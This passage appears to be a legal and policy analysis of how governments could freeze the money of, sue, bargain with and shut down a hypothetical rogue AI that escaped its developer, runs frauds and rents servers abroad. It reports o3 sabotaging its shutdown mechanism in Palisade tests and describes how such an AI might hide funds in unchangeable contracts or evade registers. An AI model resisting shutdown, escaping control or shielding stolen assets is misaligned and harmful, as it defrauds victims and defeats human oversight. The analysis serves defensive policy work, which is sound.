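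Some people used the pools for good reasons. Tyler Almeida, for example, wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. But the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers who had stolen almost $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used them to launder money. On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address on its sanctions list. In November it replaced this with a listing of 53 Ethereum addresses. The new listing described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote with crypto tokens.

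Almeida and five other users sued. In August 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for the government in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023). The judge found that Tornado Cash was an entity, that its smart contracts were property, and that the DAO had an interest in them because it profited from them. OFAC needed all three findings because the sanctions statutes let it block only property in which a foreign person or entity has an interest.

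The appeals court reversed the decision on 26 November 2024 and considered only the second point. It held that property, in ordinary usage, is something that someone can own. Nobody can own the unchangeable pools, because nobody can control them or keep others out. Even with the sanctions in force, the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

OFAC had also relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services of any nature. The court replied that a contract needs two parties, and that someone who uses an unchangeable smart contract has nobody on the other side. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which offers drinks to anyone on its owner's behalf. The appeals judges pointed out that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it, whereas the developers could not shut down the pools. They considered the code a tool for providing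 a service rather than a service itself. They acknowledged the drawbacks of leaving such technology beyond the reach of sanctions but said that only Congress could change the statute. They did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could sanction.

OFAC took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, which the Treasury attributed to a review of "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. The Treasury then argued that no dispute remained for a court to decide. The users replied that it could not escape a judgment by delisting Tornado Cash, as Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* recounts. On 28 April, the trial judge ruled the sanctions unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing them, according to Keely (2025), in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful'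 Tornado Cash Sanctions*.

The developers of Tornado Cash have fared worse than the software. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Jay Clayton, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and now head of the Super Intelligence Force, asked for a retrial on those two charges, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. The retrial is due to start on 26 April 2027, and CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash* puts the maximum sentence at 40 years. The judge has not yet ruled on Storm's request to overturn his conviction.

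The appeals court's reasoning would give little protection to a rogue AI on rented servers, because the host can unplug it like a vending machine, unlike the pools. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* also casts doubt on whether the decision protects networks that someone still controls. The AI's stablecoins and bank balances are plainly property, so the government's main difficulty under the sanctions law would be showing a foreign interest in them.

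But the decision may give developers a reason to make their contracts unchangeable. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the ability to upgrade their contracts may expose those contracts to sanctions. A rogue AI could put its ether into an unchangeable contract that paid its hosts every week. The ether would still be property, so a court could order its seizure, but nobody could carry out the order.

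### Ooki DAO

The Texas case left open whether a group without a legal form can count as an entity. A federal court in California had already dealt with a similar problem. The founders of bZeroX, a company that ran a crypto trading platform, handed control of it to a DAO in 2021, apparently hoping to put it beyond the reach of regulators. The DAO later took the name Ooki. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator of futures and similar contracts, settled with the company and its founders and sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform.

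The DAO had no office or officers, so the regulator delivered the court papers through the help box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge accepted this method in December 2022. He also held that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company. The DAO never answered. In June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

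The case is encouraging for anyone who has to sue an organisation with no address, but it depended on the DAO's human token holders, who made up the association. A rogue AI with a wallet has no members, and its 200 contractors would not qualify because they do tasks for pay and make no decisions together. If an AI bought all of a DAO's tokens, there might be no association left to sue.

### The $40 million in the worked case

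The table shows how quickly each part of the AI's money could come under control, assuming the authorities already know which accounts and addresses to look at.

| Where the money is | Who could freeze it | How fast | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million in the Wyoming company's bank accounts | The bank, on its own suspicion or under a judge's order | The same working day | The company may contest the order |
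| $25 million in stablecoins | The issuer | Hours if it cooperates; days or weeks if it insists on an order from a court in its own country | The AI can move the tokens in seconds |
| Any stablecoins the AI has swapped for bitcoin or ether | An exchange, if the coins arrive at one | Unpredictable | No issuer to ask |
| Any ether in an unchangeable contract | Nobody | Never, unless the contract pays it out to someone a court can reach | Nobody can change the contract |

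Existing law is enough to freeze the first two parts, which make up the whole $40 million. The FBI should contact the issuer before the bank, because a hold on the bank accounts would warn the AI. If the bank acted at 10 a.m. and the issuer at 4 p.m., the AI would have six hours to swap $25 million, which might take only a few minutes.

The courts would still have to divide the money. If the authorities froze all of it and only the victims had valid claims, the victims would recover about 67 cents per dollar lost. If the authorities failed to freeze the stablecoins in time, the victims would recover 25 cents. The contractors and the three hosts would probably claim unpaid wages and rent, which would leave less for the victims. Since a court has to notify everyone with a possible claim and trace the stolen money through the accounts, the first payments could easily take more than a year.

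## Would legal personhood for AI help or hinder the response?

Legal personhood would make it easier to sue an AI and collect from it, as long as a court could find the AI's money. It could also let the AI hire a lawyer and contest a freeze. Much depends on which rights and duties the status includes, because lawmakers can include some without others.

### A bundle of rights and duties

An American company can own a building, borrow money and sue, and the Supreme Court has recognised that it has some free speech rights. But it can't vote or marry, and it can't withhold documents on the ground that they would incriminate it. A court can fine it but not imprison it. Children have a different set of rights. They can own a house but can usually cancel the contracts they sign.

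A legislature could therefore give an AI only the parts of legal personhood that seemed useful. If an AI could own property and be sued, the victims in the worked case could claim their $60 million from the AI itself. Lawmakers might try to deny it the right to sue, but judges would probably be reluctant to take property from a legal person without hearing its side.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to look into giving the most sophisticated robots, in the long term, the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register linking each robot to its fund. These measures would have been important because a robot without money could not compensate the people it harmed.

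The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed the new status. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter against that status, partly because they feared manufacturers would use it to escape liability. An expert group that advised the Commission concluded in 2019 that existing persons and companies could be held responsible for the harm. By October 2020 the Parliament itself wanted the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

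### Companies for AIs to run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the Algorithmic Corporation (A-corp), which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, and an act would count as the company's only if it carried the certificate. The manager could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as a small budget for computing.

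The certificate would provide "thin" identity, which links an AI's act to a human. Owners could then be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The A-corp is also meant to provide "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that misbehaved.

Arbel and colleagues explain the need for thick identity with a story about twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If both twins are happy as long as either gets her way, Anna might confess to Betty's crimes to keep her free, and a court would have to punish both to deter them. A judge dealing with three copies of a rogue AI would likewise need to know whether each copy cared only about its own success or would be satisfied if any of them succeeded.

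Under the proposal, nobody would have to work this out in advance. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so an A-corp's manager would be careful to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their money and fail. The survivors should each behave like a single agent and respond to the threat of damages much as an ordinary company does.

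This argument is ingenious, but it depends on a high chance of getting caught. Suppose an A-corp has earned $40 million honestly and could steal another $60 million. If it escapes, it has $100 million, and if the authorities catch it, they take everything. An A-corp that cared only about its average outcome would steal unless the chance of getting caught was above 60 per cent. Competition also would not eliminate a thief that usually escaped.

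In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein compare humans and a powerful AI with different goals to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving the AI rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over wrongs would give both sides a reason not to attack. An AI that could sell its work and keep the pay would lose future income by attacking, and humans would lose the benefit of its work by destroying it.

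The future income has to be large enough, however. In the simplest model of repeated dealings, it pays to keep cooperating if

g / (1 − d) > T

where g is the gain from trade each year, d is the value of next year's gain relative to this year's, and T is the one-off gain from betrayal. An AI that earns $2 million a year and has a d of 0.9 values honest trade at $20 million, so a $60 million fraud would still tempt it. With a d of 0.98 it would value honest trade at $100 million and turn the fraud down. Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument holds only while humans have something worth trading.

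This argument is more convincing for an AI that has not yet left its developer than for the one in the worked case, which already rents servers and pays 200 contractors despite having no legal rights. Enforceable contracts would let it make longer and larger deals, but that might not be worth the risk of a court seizing its money.

### The case against personhood

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents do not need legal personhood and should not have it, because humans are responsible for what the agents do. They also think companies can already control agents well through the way programs interact. A bank, for example, can limit which requests its systems accept from an agent. Their argument is persuasive when an agent acts on behalf of a person or company, but it is less helpful for a rogue AI, because the humans who should be responsible may have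 no control over it or may be impossible to find.

Personhood could also help people avoid responsibility. A business that wanted to try something dangerous could give an AI $10,000 and tell anyone harmed to sue the AI. The A-corp would partly guard against this because its owners could be liable too, but victims would have to show that an owner could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that the threat of prison does not frighten an AI. In tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?*, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, answers his critics that legal status would let the authorities tax, supervise, penalise and even close companies run by AI. An ordinary company can't go to prison either, but its directors can, and a company with no human managers would lose that deterrent. Closing the company would hurt an AI that depended on it, but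 an AI with other copies and a crypto wallet would lose only what the company owned.

The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws prevent judges from treating an AI as a person, which few were likely to do. They do not clearly prevent software from controlling a company, so the Wyoming company in the worked case could still do business in Utah. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

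### Argentina's automated companies

In June 2026, Milei announced in the *Financial Times* a plan for "non-human corporations" that could run without human employees, but the plan's text is more modest than the announcement. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that Argentine law does not currently provide for a company without people behind it.

Argentina's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), from May, still requires one or more persons to form a company. Article 14 adds the automated company, which does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operations. Such a company must state in its statutes that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* (Culshaw, 2026) describes the bill as giving legal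 personality to AI, and quotes critics who call it a leap into the void. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* points out that the company would be the legal person, not a program such as ChatGPT.

Some of the draft's provisions would be useful against a rogue AI. The table assumes that the company in the worked case is Argentine instead of American.

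| Provision in the draft | Effect in the worked case |
|---|---|
| An automated company answers with its own assets for harm its AI causes (article 14) | Victims could claim against the $15 million without proving that any human was at fault, if the company had declared itself automated |
| Legal notices sent to the company's registered electronic address are binding (article 12) | Victims could sue even if the company had no office |
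| A court may look past a company that someone uses to break the law, without proof of intent to defraud (article 3) | The court could pursue whoever controlled the company, but here that is the AI |
| Front men are illegal and have unlimited liability for what the company cannot pay (articles 20 and 21) | If the nominee posed as an owner, he would owe the victims whatever the company couldn't pay |
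| A court may dissolve a company whose continuing main business is crime, without a criminal conviction (articles 16 and 17) | A liquidator chosen by the judge could take over the $15 million |

It is less clear whether a human would have to be in charge. In early July, CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported that an automated company would need a human administrator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, mentioned a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the version sent to the Senate as allowing AI agents to fill a company's board.

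*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that critics raised liability, state control and money laundering at a Senate hearing in June. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that it planned to require a responsible person. In iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), she promises "physical, human" control but suggests that a legal person could fill the role. If that legal person could be another automated company, investigators might have to follow a chain of companies to find a human. The May draft already lets one single-member company own another.

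The bill is not yet law. Milei has called an extraordinary session of Congress for December, limited to 11 matters, and the company law is not among those listed in El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026). Unless he adds it, Congress is unlikely to vote on it before the ordinary session opens in March 2027. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also cover automated companies but puts more emphasis on human responsibility and on identifying the real owners.

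Argentina's government has introduced parts of the reform without waiting for Congress. The companies regulator in Buenos Aires now lets a company use an electronic address as its legal address and accept cryptocurrency as capital, under a resolution described in Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). The regulator can also check some founding documents after registration instead of before.

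### What one permissive country would change

Even if Argentina passed the most permissive version of the bill, other countries could still freeze an automated company's property. An Irish court can order a Dublin bank to freeze an account whether the customer is a company from Cork or Buenos Aires. Stablecoin issuers and exchanges also have to obey the courts of the countries where they operate.

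Foreign authorities would find it harder to learn who was behind the company. Countries generally accept that a foreign company exists if its home country has registered it. An automated company from Buenos Aires could therefore rent servers in Singapore, and the police there would have to consult Argentina's register to find out who owned it. Under the May draft, anyone could consult a company's file for free, which would save time. But the file would contain no accounts or other financial information, and the names in it might be false, particularly if the registry had not yet checked them. The draft also forbids registries from adding restrictions of their own.

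Other countries could protect themselves by requiring their banks to refuse any company that cannot name a human who controls it, as American banks already must. If the main financial centres all did this, Argentine registration would do little to help an AI open a bank account abroad. Honest automated companies would also lose some of the advantage Argentina had offered them.

A foreign registration could also slow a freeze that had already begun. The company could ask the Irish court to release its money, and the judge would normally have to hear its lawyers. If the lawyers took instructions from the rogue AI, they would pass the authorities' evidence on to it, perhaps including how investigators had found the account. A court can keep some evidence secret for a while, but usually not for the whole case.

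### An AI that stays off the register

A rogue AI has little reason to register, because registering would link it to a human and make its money easier to seize. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough AIs to adopt the A-corp voluntarily, and they consider legal mandates. A mandate would have to apply to the hosts, banks and employers that deal with AIs, since a rogue AI would not obey it.

Suppose hosts and banks had to refuse any AI customer without a certificate. The AI in the worked case would then have to steal a certificate, find a host that ignored the rule or pretend to be an ordinary business, as it already does through its Wyoming company. To catch it, hosts would have to check all their business customers more closely, which would be expensive and intrusive. The rule would still do some good, because the AI would have fewer hosts to choose from and might need more nominees, any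 of whom could talk to the police.

Argentina's approach to decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) uses legal benefits to encourage identity checks, but doesn't mandate them. A DAO's protocol would have to restrict membership stakes to people with verified identities, according to *Algocracia y DAO*, an Argentine law article, but a spokesperson for the presidency told CNA that DAOs could stay anonymous if they went without the new benefits. This approach is reasonable for a club of cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who may want to sign a lease or sue a supplier. An AI that is committing fraud would probably give up the benefits to stay anonymous.

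A ban on AI personhood is no more effective against such an AI. The AI in the worked case has acquired $40 million without being a legal person anywhere. A ban would keep humans answerable for the agents they use, but it would not help when no human is responsible for the AI.

Registration would help more against an AI that registered while it was under control and went rogue later. Its owner or a court could cancel the certificate, and everyone who checked certificates would know to stop dealing with it. Investigators would also have a record of its banks, hosts and suppliers. These are good reasons to try A-corps with human owners for lawful businesses, but A-corps would do little in the worked case, where the AI escaped without a certificate.

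### Bargaining with a rogue AI

If the authorities could not find every copy, they might consider a deal. In the worked case, American officials could offer to keep the model's weights in secure storage instead of deleting them. In return they could ask the AI to stop its frauds, list its servers and hand over the keys to the $25 million in stablecoins.

The offer would appeal to the AI only if it saw a stored copy as a way to pursue its goals. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models might act to avoid being shut down. But Arbel and colleagues warn that such a promise has no effect if the weights aren't what the AI cares about preserving. The AI might instead care about a running copy with all its memories, or about the three copies as a group.

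Experiments by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues discuss, offer a little evidence that saving a copy might make some models more willing to stop. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers told it to let "the machine" be shut down rather than itself. Among models that already resisted, resistance increased when the researchers added that the machine held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again. These were short tests on 2025 models that had no money or servers of their own.

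No single official could make the whole bargain. An American prosecutor can agree not to charge a person, but nobody can charge an AI with a crime. Paying the AI would require money from Congress, and the Supreme Court held in 1947 that an official who exceeds his authority does not bind the government. Officials couldn't let the AI keep money that its victims had a right to reclaim. The president could order federal agencies to preserve the weights, but the next president could reverse the order, and the developer might object that the weights were its property. Ireland, Singapore and Brazil would have to make their own promises, unless an international commission had a mandate to negotiate for them.

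The AI could not enforce the promise, because it cannot sue. An A-corp could sue, but American courts usually award only money when the federal government breaks a contract, so a judge probably would not order officials to preserve a copy of the AI. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce the government's promises to humans as well. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), the Supreme Court barred a lawsuit by a couple who said the CIA had broken its promise to support them in return for spying. People still agree to spy for the CIA, presumably because they expect it to keep most of its promises. A government could make its promise more credible by giving a copy of the AI to an independent trustee, under a contract that the trustee could enforce.

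The AI's promises would be even less reliable. The Irish copy might accept a deal that the Singaporean copy rejected, and an AI that has defrauded people of $60 million might well lie about how many copies exist. Officials could see on the public ledger within minutes whether the $25 million had reached an address they controlled, so it would make sense to ask for the money first. They could also ask each listed host to confirm that its server was off, but they could not prove that the list was complete.

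Negotiating would also give the AI time to start more copies, and other AIs might learn that escaping can get them an offer. Talks could still be worthwhile to recover the money, or to occupy the AI while the three hosts prepare to act together. But if officials used the talks only as cover for a shutdown, the next rogue AI would have good reason not to believe them.

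## When may one state act against an AI running in another?

A state that finds a rogue AI on a foreign server generally needs the other government's permission to switch it off. International law lets a state apply its criminal law to some acts abroad, but its police may not enforce that law in another country without consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927. Extending a state's criminal law to more acts abroad would not change the rule. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), for example, suggests that Britain might extend its jurisdiction to more of the cross-border crimes that AI agents facilitate. A British court could then try a foreigner who had rented a server in Brazil on an AI's behalf, if the police caught him in Britain, but the police would still have no power over the server.

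Officials can violate another state's sovereignty remotely. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential handbook on the law of cyber operations, a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping its governmental functions, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (2026) explains. Enforcing criminal law is a governmental function, so FBI agents who remotely shut down a server in Brazil would probably violate Brazil's sovereignty even if they damaged nothing. Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, but most states that have published a view treat it as one.

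### Asking for help

The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one country's justice ministry sends another a formal request. Officials in the receiving country review it and, if necessary, ask a judge for an order. In 2013 a panel advising President Obama reported that American authorities took about ten months on average to answer such requests from abroad, during which a rogue AI could change hosts many times.

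The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime with about 80 members, provides a faster way to preserve data. One member can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while the formal request goes through, and each member runs a contact point that is open day and night. Brazil is a member, but as of 2025 Ireland had signed without ratifying and Singapore had not joined.

The Convention mainly helps investigators collect evidence, but it also requires members to let their police make data inaccessible on a computer they search. Brazilian police could therefore probably disable a copy of the AI if the United States asked, though the Convention sets no deadline for doing so. A 2022 protocol provides for quicker help in emergencies, but few states have ratified it. The protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to a person's life or safety, but the AI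 in the worked case has only taken money.

Asking the host directly can be much quicker. Most hosts forbid fraud in their terms of service and can suspend a customer within minutes. Because the host decides for itself, under its own contract, the request rarely raises a sovereignty problem. However, hosts have good reason to check who is asking, because criminals have posed as police to obtain customers' data.

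Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can compel a company within American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. The Act does not provide for shutting down a customer's server, and it would not apply to a host that did business only in Brazil.

### Botnet takedowns

The best evidence of how states cooperate against unwanted software comes from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Emotet, one of the largest, spread by email, and its operators sold access to the infected machines. In January 2021 authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Canada, Britain, the United States and Ukraine took over its several hundred servers. American investigators had counted about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide since April 2020.

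The police replaced the criminals' software on some of those servers with their own file. Infected computers downloaded it as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals and, on 25 April, removed Emotet. Dutch police had used a hacking power that requires a judge's authorisation. American investigators described the operation in a warrant application to a federal court in North Carolina and stressed that foreign police, not the FBI, had replaced the file on the overseas server. Emotet returned in November 2021, when the operators of another botnet began installing it on machines they already controlled.

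The FBI took a more direct part in the operation against Qakbot in August 2023, together with France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia. It found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Under warrants from a federal court in Los Angeles, it redirected Qakbot's traffic through its own servers and sent the infected computers a program that uninstalled the malware. It also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. By December, security researchers had found new versions of Qakbot in circulation.

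Since 2016, American rules have let one judge authorise a remote search of infected computers in many federal districts, but they give that judge no authority over computers abroad. The uninstaller nevertheless went to machines in other countries, probably without the prior agreement of every government concerned. No government seems to have protested publicly. This suggests that states tolerate a small intrusion that removes malware from a victim's computer, though it does not prove that they consider it lawful. They might well object if the FBI shut down a rented server, since its owner would lose a customer and other people might be using the same machine.

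Police would also find it harder to use this technique against a rogue AI. The infected computers took orders from servers that the police had captured, whereas three copies of an AI might take orders from nobody. The technique can also be slow. German police opened their Emotet investigation in August 2018, almost two and a half years before the takedown. Both botnets came back within a year because people who could rebuild them were still free, and a rogue AI might be able to come back from a single surviving copy.

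### Holding a state responsible

If another state were behind the AI, the victims' governments could demand that the state stop, and could act against that state if it refused. A state is responsible for its own organs and for anyone it instructs, directs or controls, as Albader (2023) explains in discussing weapon malfunctions. Alternatives Humanitaires applies the same requirement of control to armed groups that use AI. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, defines control narrowly. In 1986 it held that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses of the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, armed and trained, because it lacked effective control of the operations in question.

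A rogue AI that no state directs fails this test. Brazil would not become responsible for the frauds merely because the AI rented a server there, nor would the United States because the developer is American. But a state can become responsible later by adopting someone else's acts as its own, for example if it protected the server to get a share of the stolen money.

The case would be different if the AI had escaped from a state's own armed forces. EJIL: Talk! asks what would follow if a state's defensive AI mounted an operation abroad without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that the law must rely increasingly on objective criteria, because there may be no evidence of anyone's intention. On this view, the state could not excuse itself simply by saying that nobody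 intended the operation. The players in RAND's exercise wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed, so officials would need to settle such questions early.

**Due diligence.** A state that does not direct the AI may still have a duty to do something about it. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in the Corfu Channel. The court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The duty requires reasonable efforts, not success. Because it also depends on knowledge, Brazil could not breach it before learning of the AI. The first legal step should therefore be a dated notice to the Brazilian government with enough evidence to act on.

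States disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace. Britain and Israel have doubted that enough state practice exists to establish it. Just Security says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents developed and deployed in their territory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a firmer basis in the human right to life. It argues that a state must address threats that arise in its territory and endanger lives elsewhere, including an AI that humans can no longer control. That argument would be useful if the AI were attacking hospitals, but it adds little if the AI commits only fraud. American officials should also be careful with it, because a duty to prevent such threats would also apply to the country where the AI was developed.

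**Countermeasures.** If Brazil breached its duty, an injured state could respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but are lawful in response to another state's breach. They must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. Their purpose must be to make Brazil comply, and they must end once it does. The injured state should normally first ask Brazil to comply, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

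*Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* observes that these rights are heavily centred on states, so the legal target would be Brazil even if the practical target were one server. Deleting the copy of the AI fits these rights poorly, because it would do Brazil's job instead of pressing Brazil to do it. States also disagree about whether they must give notice before a cyber countermeasure and whether an ally may take one on the injured state's behalf. Estonia thinks allies may, while France has said they may not.

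### Necessity

Necessity is better suited to a rogue AI because it does not depend on any state having done wrong. Under Article 25 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), it excuses an act that would otherwise be unlawful. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. That contribution must be substantial, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The United States would therefore probably not lose the defence just because an American company had developed the AI.

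The commentaries give an example that resembles a rogue AI in some ways. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. No state had sent it there to do harm. After other attempts to contain the oil failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. A server in Brazil, by contrast, is on Brazilian territory, often in a building with many other customers' machines.

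The worked case would fail at least two of the conditions. Losses of $60 million are terrible for the victims but hardly a grave peril to an essential interest of the United States. Deleting the Brazilian copy is also not the only way to protect people, as long as officials can freeze the money or persuade the host. If the AI were disabling hospitals and Brazil did not respond for a day, the argument for deleting the copy would be much stronger. The state that acted might still have to compensate a Brazilian business whose data it destroyed by mistake.

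Germany and the Netherlands accept that necessity can justify some cyber operations. The danger is that the state claiming an emergency is also the first to judge whether there is one. Courts have been strict when reviewing such claims later. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that the defence existed but refused to let Hungary use it to abandon a dam project on the Danube, partly because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. This strictness is sensible, but a court would rule years after the state had shut down the server running the AI.

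### Self-defence

The law on armed force is stricter still. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* lists only three exceptions to the ban on force between states: consent, authorisation by the UN Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack. Deleting software remotely may not count as force, but bombing a data centre does. In 2026 Iran attacked targets in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, including data centres. According to Just Security, this bombardment undeniably started an armed conflict between Iran and those two countries.

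A cyber operation must be grave to count as an armed attack, and states usually assess this by comparing its effects with those of a conventional attack. The frauds in the worked case fall far below this threshold. An AI that derailed trains or caused explosions at chemical plants might reach it.

A state would then face an older dispute about whether it may defend itself against a non-state attacker. In 2014 the United States told the Security Council that it could strike the Islamic State in Syria because the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to stop the group's attacks. Brazil rejects that approach, and states in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) that only an armed attack attributable to a state gives rise to self-defence. The ICJ described self-defence in similar terms in 2004, though some of its judges disagreed. Even the American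 approach was designed for groups of people, and nobody has established that it covers software without human leaders.

Any force in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) treats force as necessary only if the victim state has no reasonably available alternative. A cooperative host government can have the server disconnected, so a strike would be lawful only in an extreme case where nobody in the host country could or would disconnect it.

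### Three measures with global effects

Authorities can disconnect a rogue AI's servers only if they know where the servers are. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe for humanity and the US government. He assesses three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and on its own. None looks reliable, and all could do serious harm.

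A **countering AI** would be a specialised program that spread across computers to fight the rogue AI, either by using up the computing power it needed or by finding and removing its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other measures, but highly speculative. The government could give its program whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But if the program were independent enough to defeat the rogue AI, the government might be unable to control it. Just Security warns that a government that lost control of its hacking agents could cause dangerous escalation between states, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* notes that AI makes the effects of such tools harder to predict.

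Within the United States, a judge could perhaps authorise such a program under a warrant, as judges did for Qakbot. Other governments could consent to its use on computers in their own countries. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* examines whether such tools can comply with the rules on self-defence, countermeasures and necessity. Necessity would be particularly hard to plead, because someone must weigh the harm to each state, and a program that spreads by itself may reach countries that nobody considered.

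Shutting down parts of the internet could stop the AI's copies from spreading or coordinating, but it would not remove them. Vermeer doubts the United States could shut down the internet worldwide without help from other governments and many private companies, because the network has so many alternative routes. A capable AI might find a way around a partial shutdown. People would also lose essential services, and the teams hunting the AI would struggle to coordinate.

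No government has the authority to shut down the whole internet, so a coordinated shutdown would require dozens of separate national decisions. Each government can restrict its own part, and the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, lets members suspend international services if they notify the others immediately. An American president could invoke section 706 of the Communications Act only if there were a war or a threat of war.

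**A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse** is meant to damage electronics on the ground. The United States would create one by detonating nuclear weapons in space. In Vermeer's rough illustration, covering a tenth of the world's land takes about 150 detonations. Buildings would protect many computers, and nobody could know how many the pulse would disable without trying it. It could also destroy the electricity supply that people need to survive and to respond to the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

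A nuclear explosion in space is also the hardest of the three measures to justify legally. A 1963 treaty forbids it, although lawyers dispute whether the treaty applies in wartime. Self-defence would not justify damaging the power supplies of countries that had attacked nobody, and the harm to those countries would rule out a defence of necessity. The Security Council is the only body that could arguably authorise it. Yet under American practice the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so this measure would need fewer people to agree than the other two, although it is the most destructive.

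Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, but considers them preferable to an electromagnetic pulse when the authorities know what to target. In the worked case the authorities know all three hosts, so they should have no reason to consider a global measure. Vermeer also recommends that governments prepare joint responses before a crisis.

### The servers in Singapore and Brazil

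Singapore's consent removes the problem of sovereignty. Its police can seize a computer they suspect someone used in a crime, so the simplest plan is for them to act on evidence from the FBI. If Singapore prefers that the FBI delete the copy remotely, the two governments should agree in writing which machine the FBI may enter, what it may copy and who pays for mistakes. The FBI would still violate sovereignty if it followed the AI to a machine the agreement doesn't cover.

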